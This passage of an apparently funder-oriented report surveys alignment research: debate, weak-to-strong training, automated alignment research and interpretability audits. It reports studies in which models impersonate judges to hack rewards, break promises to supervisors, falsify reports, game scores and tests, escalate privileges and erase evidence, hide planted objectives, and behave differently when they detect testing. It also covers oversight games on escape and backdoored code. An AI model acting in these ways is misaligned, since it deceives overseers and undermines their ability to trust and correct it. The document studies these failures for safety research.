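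The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 1/64 for the drug argument and 1/125,000 for the safety argument. The estimator must keep a dishonest prover's unearned reward below this amount, and the computation it needs grows with the inverse square of the amount it allows. If every available argument is too unstable, the protocol rejects a correct conclusion along with the false ones. That is safer than accepting a false conclusion, but a developer may never get a positive case that its system is safe.

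The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim, and the human must judge the last one correctly. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a protocol for problems with stable arguments. No other protocol can beat it on those problems if protocols can only question human judges and see their answers. More theory of this kind therefore can't do much better on those problems without a closer model of how people judge.

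### What training does to a judge

A judge may do well on a fixed set of answers but badly once training rewards whatever the judge approves, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by training a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, deciding the rewards. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

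When the judge saw only the proposed solution, its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers also trained a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also did not collapse after the peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points because, without correct answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

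The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrain the players. They also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the right verdict, so an AI critic can have the knowledge a reviewer needs without being able to convey it.

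Training can also make a model more inclined to follow graders in general. This is hard to detect, because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader and developer agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two by changing what the model believed. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could complete only by using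 a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. In tests on harmless matters of coding style, the grader's influence also rose on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the rise was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. These results come from only one training run, with an automated grader rather than a person.

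These results limit what scalable oversight can achieve even if checking is easy. A better grader gives verdicts closer to what people want during training. But a model that has learned to follow the grader may still act differently where it expects no grader or a worse one.

### When the overseer falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight changes as the overseer becomes weaker relative to the model it checks. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and related each side's success to its general ability. They measured ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger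 one, which then checks the next. The table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds when the last model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
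| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but its success rate should be compared with the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The chance of success generally falls further as the gap widens. Chains are fragile because every step has to work, so five independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.

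These percentages don't predict how well real oversight would work, because the models are old, the researchers told them to misbehave, and each game's rules affect how hard the overseer's job is. How each side improves with ability is more informative. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they were debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers wrote working backdoors more often, though they hid them no better. A funder could use trends like these to decide which kinds of oversight deserve further work.

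### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023, using a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a larger one for superhuman AI. They trained the larger model on the small model's labels and found that it could outperform the small model.

Weak-to-strong training can work because the strong model has already learned much before it sees the labels. If it can already tell sound code from faulty code, imperfect labels may be enough to show that its trainers want this distinction. Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage because they contain no pattern to learn, but systematic mistakes are worse. If the people labelling research reports always approve long and confident ones, a model will predict their labels better by learning what they approve of than by learning what is true.

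The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by weak supervisor − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

A score of 0% means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues' experiment can be scored this way, though it used a judge's rewards rather than fixed labels. The weak judge could solve 66.70% of the problems itself. The strong model reached 72.63% when trained on the judge's verdicts alone and 77.30% when trained on correct answers, so the verdicts recovered 5.93 of a possible 10.60 points, or 56%. When a critic helped the judge, the strong model reached 74.74%, recovering 76% of the possible gain.

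Kenton and colleagues themselves report 45% for the same result. They measure from the 72.63% the model reached without a critic, so debate recovers 2.11 of the remaining 4.67 points. Anyone comparing such scores between grant proposals needs to check the starting point each one uses.

Calculating the score requires correct answers, which are available in mathematics. Funders would most want the score for alignment research beyond human ability, but it can't be calculated there because nobody has a model trained on correct answers to compare with.

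Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for any training that relies on generalisation. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it becomes good at designing better ones. But to measure whether the skill carried over, someone has to be able to judge the new designs. They suggest that researchers could either learn to predict how models generalise or use scalable oversight to judge performance on the real task.

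Using scalable oversight again relies on the premise that checking AI work is easier than doing it, but to a lesser extent. People could carefully check a sample of a model's work and use the result to decide whether to trust the rest, rather than judge everything it produces in training. Weak-to-strong training is therefore a partial hedge against the possibility that checking is hard. It can succeed when most labels are unreliable, but if nobody can judge even the sample, nobody can tell whether it has succeeded.

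Another approach is to improve the weak supervision itself. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combined many imperfect AI checkers, giving more weight to those estimated to be more accurate. Using the combined score to choose among a model's answers gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, and the method needed correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. But it infers each checker's accuracy partly from how often the checkers agree, and it assumes that their mistakes are independent, so checkers that make the same mistakes would agree with one another and look accurate.

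### What the money buys

If checking is easy, this line of work gives developers a way to reward AI for research that people could not judge alone. So far the gains are modest, and the clearest ones come from code, puzzles and mathematics. Some may also take little effort, since a single critique achieved so much.

If checking is hard, this research is mostly useful for showing where oversight fails. A developer can test whether Elasky and colleagues' two conditions hold before relying on a critic. The theory of debate identifies arguments too unstable for debate to confirm. Højmark and colleagues' method can reveal that a training run is making a model more responsive to its grader. A developer could use such results to decide when to stop trusting its overseers, and people who favour a slowdown could cite them as evidence. Experiments that measure how hard checking is in each field would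 add to these results.

Scalable oversight therefore differs slightly from line O of the budget model, which was worth nothing in the hard-checking case. Suppose this kind of knowledge gives scalable oversight a fifth of its usual value in that case. Under logarithmic returns, someone who puts only a 30% chance on easy checking would then raise scalable oversight's share of the field's budget from 30% to about 39%. This applies only if the grants pay for work that looks for failures. A project that tries only to raise a judge's score may produce little of lasting value if checking is hard.

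AI companies already pay for much of this research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists "most of the industry" as the funder of a category that includes papers on both debate and weak-to-strong training. It also lists an amplified oversight team at Google DeepMind and a scalable alignment team under Leike at Anthropic. But safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies it compared.

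Some of this work depends on AI companies. Kenton and colleagues did their training experiments at Google DeepMind, and Højmark and colleagues needed unreleased versions of o3. But university researchers ran much of the largest human trial described here, and others helped repair the theory of prover-estimator debate. Irving worked on that theory at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A donor's money probably adds most in trials with human judges, theory, and independent attempts to make oversight fail, where it is less likely to replace what a company would have spent anyway.

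## Using AI to do alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI agents do a growing share of the research on aligning later AI systems. No other research line depends as much on the premise that checking AI work is easier than doing it. People would use the agents' results to decide whether the next system is safe to release, and that system would then help research the one after it.

### Leike's plan

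Leike set out the idea in 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's version is an AI that is aligned enough, and good enough at alignment research, to speed up the work of aligning more capable systems. People would check its work, use the good parts to build a better system, and repeat, so nobody would have to solve alignment for every future AI in advance.

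Such an AI would not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because it could work faster and try more things at once. Leike wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. He also saw a danger that such an AI might speed up AI progress more than alignment, because alignment research involves much the same daily work as other machine-learning research, and an AI that can do one can probably do the other. He expected AI to take over machine-learning research in any case.

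OpenAI adopted a version of the plan a year later. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Within four years, the team aimed to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The best of a million ideas is useful only if someone can identify it. The plan therefore depends on the premise that checking work is easier than doing it, which Leike defended for alignment research in his 2023 talk. Comments on the 2022 essay also raised the possibility that developers will build systems that require conceptual progress to make safe, and will do so before they have an AI that can make that progress.

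### Which research to automate first

Carlsmith argues that Leike's goal is easier than aligning a superintelligence with human labour alone. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also align an AI at the level of the best human researchers, which is no harder, and then use its help to align the superintelligence. The reverse may not hold, so using AI help could work even if human labour alone would fail. He also expects this approach to be faster, which matters if AI is speeding up its own development while safety research still moves at human speed.

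Much of his essay is about how people could evaluate the work. A physicist could check the equations in a string theory textbook, which is output-based evaluation. Someone who can't follow the equations could ask who wrote the book and how, which is process-based evaluation. People normally combine the two. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but may have no comparable evidence about an AI. Reviewers may therefore need to examine an AI's paper more closely than a human's, even if the papers are equally good.

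Process-based evaluation uses an AI's behaviour where people can check its work to predict its behaviour where they can't. Researchers can also look for evidence in its internal workings. All this evidence is much less reliable if the AI is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, because a schemer has reason to behave well in experiments. People would then have to rely on examining the output well enough to catch deliberate sabotage. Carlsmith considers it very dangerous to get research from schemers, though less so for experimental than for conceptual work.

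AI output is easiest to check where a single number measures success, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder to check because people have to interpret experiments, but further experiments can test what those interpretations predict. Mathematicians can check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people argue but never see the answer, and their disagreements persist. Alignment research includes all of these. For example, a score can measure whether a model has become less sycophantic, while finding out what made it sycophantic is ordinary science. Deciding whether many such findings show that the model is safe is partly conceptual.

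Carlsmith would therefore start by automating research that people can test with experiments or formal methods. Large numbers of AI experimenters could then improve the ways of checking conceptual work, for example by trying many forms of debate or studying models' internals on a scale human teams can't match. At first, people would rely on the premise that checking work is easier than doing it only where it is most likely to hold.

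This order works only if the conceptual questions can wait. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first AI alignment researcher won't require major advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that the argument that such a system is safe would be partly conceptual. He also thinks developers would still need to hold back AI progress, because rushing this research would be extremely dangerous.

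A reply on the forum LessWrong to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes a disadvantage for alignment research that may be permanent. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, and they can recover from a failed attempt. For alignment, they have only human judgement, which may be faulty, and they may not get a second attempt. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, and if so, no amount of spending on automating alignment research would change that.

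### How sound results can lead to a wrong decision

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the decision that the next system is safe. They argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the research agents are not scheming.

In their account, the research aims to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that among many agents with an estimated risk of 1%, about one in a hundred is actually scheming. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research. An early error can therefore undermine every later assessment.

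Assessing an agent's safety involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers can't safely give an agent the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the agent itself. Work that seems routine also involves judgement. An agent that writes a test has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

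Errors in these tasks will concentrate where reviewers miss them, because training on human approval removes the errors people notice. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 errors, 90 of which reviewers can recognise. If training removes nine-tenths of those 90, 19 errors remain, including the 10 that reviewers can't recognise. The research has far fewer errors than before, but the share that review can't catch has risen from 10% to 53%.

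Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. An agent might make a mistake no human would think to look for, such as putting the words "scheming test" in a file name and so alerting the model it is testing. Agents may also write more than anyone can review carefully, or use arguments no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures from April 2026 as evidence that models already pass off bad work as good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. But people caught these cases, so it is still a prediction that more errors will survive review in AI-written research than in human research.

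Correlated evidence can mislead even if each result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. For example, suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that the agent is scheming, and each paper reports one test that an honest agent always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the estimated risk to 0.024%.

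Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer passes every test. A schemer's chance of passing all ten is 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101. The risk after ten passes is then

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

This is about a hundred times the risk the developer would calculate by treating the papers as independent.

| Tests passed | Estimated risk if the developer assumes independence | Risk if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong |
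|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

More papers of the same kind hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the theory. Research that reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 5% would roughly halve the risk, to 1.3%. This gives funders a reason to pay for work that tests assumptions many papers share, though such work is difficult because nobody has noticed some of those assumptions.

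Finally, developers have no safe way to learn from a wrong deployment. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. But if a developer releases a dangerous agent because of a wrong assessment, the correction may come too late. Developers do learn from releasing weaker agents, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' written reasoning often reveals their intentions. Methods that work on these models may fail beyond human level. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. At least one of them still sees a role for automation, since Irving's organisation, Resolution, is betting on combining it with theory.

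People already struggle with such assessments. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

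### What the agents have achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to improve weak-to-strong training, an alignment problem in which progress can be scored numerically as the share of the performance gap recovered. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings, and recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

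The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak supervisor. They discovered other correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team had not predicted these tricks, and when it blocked some, the agents found others. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and keep the luckiest, so the 97% probably overstates their success.

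For these reasons, the researchers also tried the agents' methods on new problems. The best method worked on both mathematics and programming, while another worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspected they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew.

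Wen and colleagues report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. This is informal evidence that checking is easier than doing, from a problem where a score had already picked out the promising methods. The researchers expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that are hard to verify.

Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it scored better on three to five benchmarks without significantly losing general abilities. For all ten failures, the model retrained with the agents' top method outscored the original on a benchmark the agents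 had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

For comparison, 28 researchers with alignment experience each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could test and revise their methods, which the researchers could not, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

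The results are more informative about cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the computing power for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. But the agents did not eliminate the failures. In comparison runs on sycophancy, they closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Monitoring also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

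AI companies already use agents widely in their own research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers all AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads or how good that research is.

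Outsiders can't easily check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators from several organisations access like that of its own risk assessors.

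### What a good score leaves open

Chen and colleagues' experiment used unseen benchmarks to show that an improvement can extend beyond the tests an agent optimised for. But an unseen benchmark for deception still measures a known failure, so the experiment doesn't show that fixing ten known failures prevents an eleventh that nobody has thought to measure. Even for a single failure, the agents needed several benchmarks, because improvements from optimising for only one did not generalise.

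Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the half-hour training runs Chen and colleagues used. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The researchers tried the method on a model close to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than developers of open models have reported using. But Sonnet had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score,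 and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

Someone still has to decide what to measure, and agents are weaker at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals. The gap may be closing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But models have done worse than human experts when tested on judging research proposals. Until they improve, people will have to supply this judgement, which the safety of the whole plan depends on.

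### What the money buys

If AI work is easy to check, agents may be the cheapest source of alignment research. But AI companies have the best models and their own reasons to use them, so a donor who pays for more agents may add little. Good measures are scarcer than agents, and Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. A donor could pay people to build benchmarks for failures that have none, and to check whether agents' methods work on other models and data.

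Carlsmith expects companies to put great effort into general methods for checking AI work, because they need such methods to automate valuable fields such as biology. He is less sure that these methods will arrive in time or work for conceptual alignment research, so grants are likely to add more for that research.

Even if checking is hard, AI agents can reduce failures that have good measures. But paying for more agents could do harm if a developer takes many such results as proof that the whole system is safe. Withholding money won't stop companies from automating research, but a donor can pay outsiders to test how well people check that research.

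Some of this work could show that the problem is hard. Carlsmith points out that even if AIs that do research as well as the best humans could not solve alignment, automated research could help reveal this and give people a reason to hold back. Bowkis and colleagues propose several suitable experiments. In one, an agent hides errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. In another, non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can grade. In a third, agents continue a research project from its early notes, and the researchers know the outcome but the agents' training data did not include it.

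If reviewers missed many of the planted errors, that would be strong evidence that the premise is false for this kind of research. Catching nearly all of them would be weaker evidence in its favour, because planted errors may be easier to find than the errors that remain after training on human approval. Independent groups could probably run many of these experiments on publicly available models. The results would be more useful if a developer said beforehand how many missed errors would make it stop handing research over to AI.

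## Interpretability as a second way of checking

Interpretability may provide evidence about how an AI produced its research, even when nobody can tell whether the research is sound. Suppose a model designs a test for deception and no reviewer can find anything wrong with it. If the model's internal state showed that it was leaving a gap on purpose, reviewers could reject the test without finding the gap.

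Auditors have already seen something similar in code. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that text generated from the model's internal state described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

### From numbers to a claim

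A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and works on these before it produces more words. A sparse autoencoder is one way to read activations. It learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the activation at one point in a text by adding a few of them together. Its output is a list of those patterns with their strengths. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the patterns come without labels. A person or another model reads the texts where a pattern is strongest and labels it, for example as "Texas".

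The label is only a hypothesis. Researchers can test whether it predicts where the pattern will appear in new text, but a label can pass this test by naming something that tends to occur alongside the real cause. Changing the activation is a better test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment that did this on Claude Haiku 3.5 with a related kind of dictionary. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a Texas pattern became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Such tests take a great deal of human work for each prompt, so they can cover only a tiny share of what a model does.

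Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce sentences instead of a list of patterns. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the match, the higher the reward for the description. The score is

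1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions were no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The descriptions in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This check needs no human judge, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it tests the wrong thing, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* supports part of this argument. In that 2026 study, a second model used the descriptions to pick the true account of a conversation over a false one, and was right in all 320 comparisons. But the accounts covered only facts that anyone could check by reading the conversation, so the study did not test claims about the model's own processing.

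Some descriptions are false. One, for a rhyme about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring points in a text, because recurring claims about the text itself were more often true. They also tested one description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout it, converting both versions back into activations and adding the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended its rhyme in line with the edit about half the time.

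Whether a model believes it is being tested is harder to establish, since nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making test prompts more realistic generally made descriptions mentioning a test less common. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state tracking artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. This difference hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know which tests look unrealistic to the model, but it matters a great deal if the developer's safety argument depends on what the model believes.

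Bazzani and Mossing measured how well the training score tracks usefulness to an auditor. They used questions with known answers, such as when a book was written, and descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen usually answered better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions revealed information it could not otherwise report. All the researchers' measures improved early in training. After that, the training score kept improving as the rebuilt activations got closer to the originals, but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer.

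### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can test more realistic investigations against a known answer by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 quirks that supposedly earn high scores from the automated graders used in AI training. The quirks included putting chocolate in recipes and avoiding telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the quirks and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without being told its hidden objective, and three of them found it.

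In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes what appears to be the same exercise and says that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier success on this task depended heavily on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the fake study. If a model developed a hidden goal on its own, there might be no such document.

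Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden motive, without access to that model's training data. The agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the model's activations, and in under 3% when it had only other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the activation descriptions and found this described as a known bias of automated graders.

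This is a real improvement, but the agent had help that most auditors would lack. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a relevant pattern. When they read from a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them. An auditor without that earlier work could easily have picked the wrong layer.

The highest success rates of 2026 came from tools that did not look inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool had another AI write the openings of many documents for the model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%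 overall and to nearly 87% on the easiest group of models.

Tools that used the models' internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on that easiest group. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Every model had something to find and the investigator was allowed ten guesses, so these rates also don't measure how often it would flag a harmless model.

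Sheshadri and colleagues found it easy to check whether evidence fitted a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed patterns related to programming contests, but the investigator did not work out that the model was writing fake solutions that only passed the tests. This is some evidence for the verification premise within auditing. However, the researchers could confirm the right hypothesis because they had planted the behaviour, and with a new model nobody has a known answer to check against.

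Behaviour that nobody planted may be harder to explain. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects unexpected behaviour from models responding to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma said in 26 of 30 attempts that a line of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually produced 2 to 11. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

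They then asked AI predictors whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some predictors could use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a tool that answers questions about activations. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use them. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. The test excluded methods that change activations, such as the one used in the Texas experiment, and predicting a coding mistake differs from spotting deception. Still, funders have reason to be cautious about results that come only from planted behaviours.

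### How reliable interpretability needs to be

Amodei hopes for a test comparable to an MRI scan that would very likely reveal a wide range of problems in an AI model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on such a scan being possible within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The auditing results published since then fall well short of the 2027 goal.

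Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied within weeks in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. He now thinks that interpretability also falls short of the strict standard used in that argument to judge tests of a model's behaviour. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but they cannot easily show that there is none, because they might have missed it.

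Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that a model is scheming, and an audit never accuses an honest model. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining risk is

0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

where d is the chance that the audit would have caught a schemer.

| Chance of catching a schemer | Risk after the audit finds nothing |
|---|---|
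| 15% | 17.5% |
| 58% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.025% |

The first two rows use the success rates for planted behaviours, and real schemers may be harder to catch. Running an audit that catches 15% of schemers ten times would catch 80% of them if the runs were independent. But runs that all examined the wrong layer wouldn't be independent, because they would all miss the same schemers.

Nanda suggests 99.9% as a rough meaning of "highly reliable" and doubts that human researchers will reach that level by any method. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems, a much lower standard, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as success. Nanda makes an exception for the possibility that large numbers of AIs might do the research, because he does not think he can predict what they would achieve. Even then, he would prioritize scalable oversight and other ways of controlling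 AI over interpretability.

One reader of Nanda's post suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover only tiny parts of models, and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its plans accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would choose practical problems on which it could measure progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations, but later thought it had learned far more from trying to use them. For example, it had expected detectors built from them to cope better with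 unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model could often tell that it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activations on two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They could discover that the original result was misleading without fully understanding the model.

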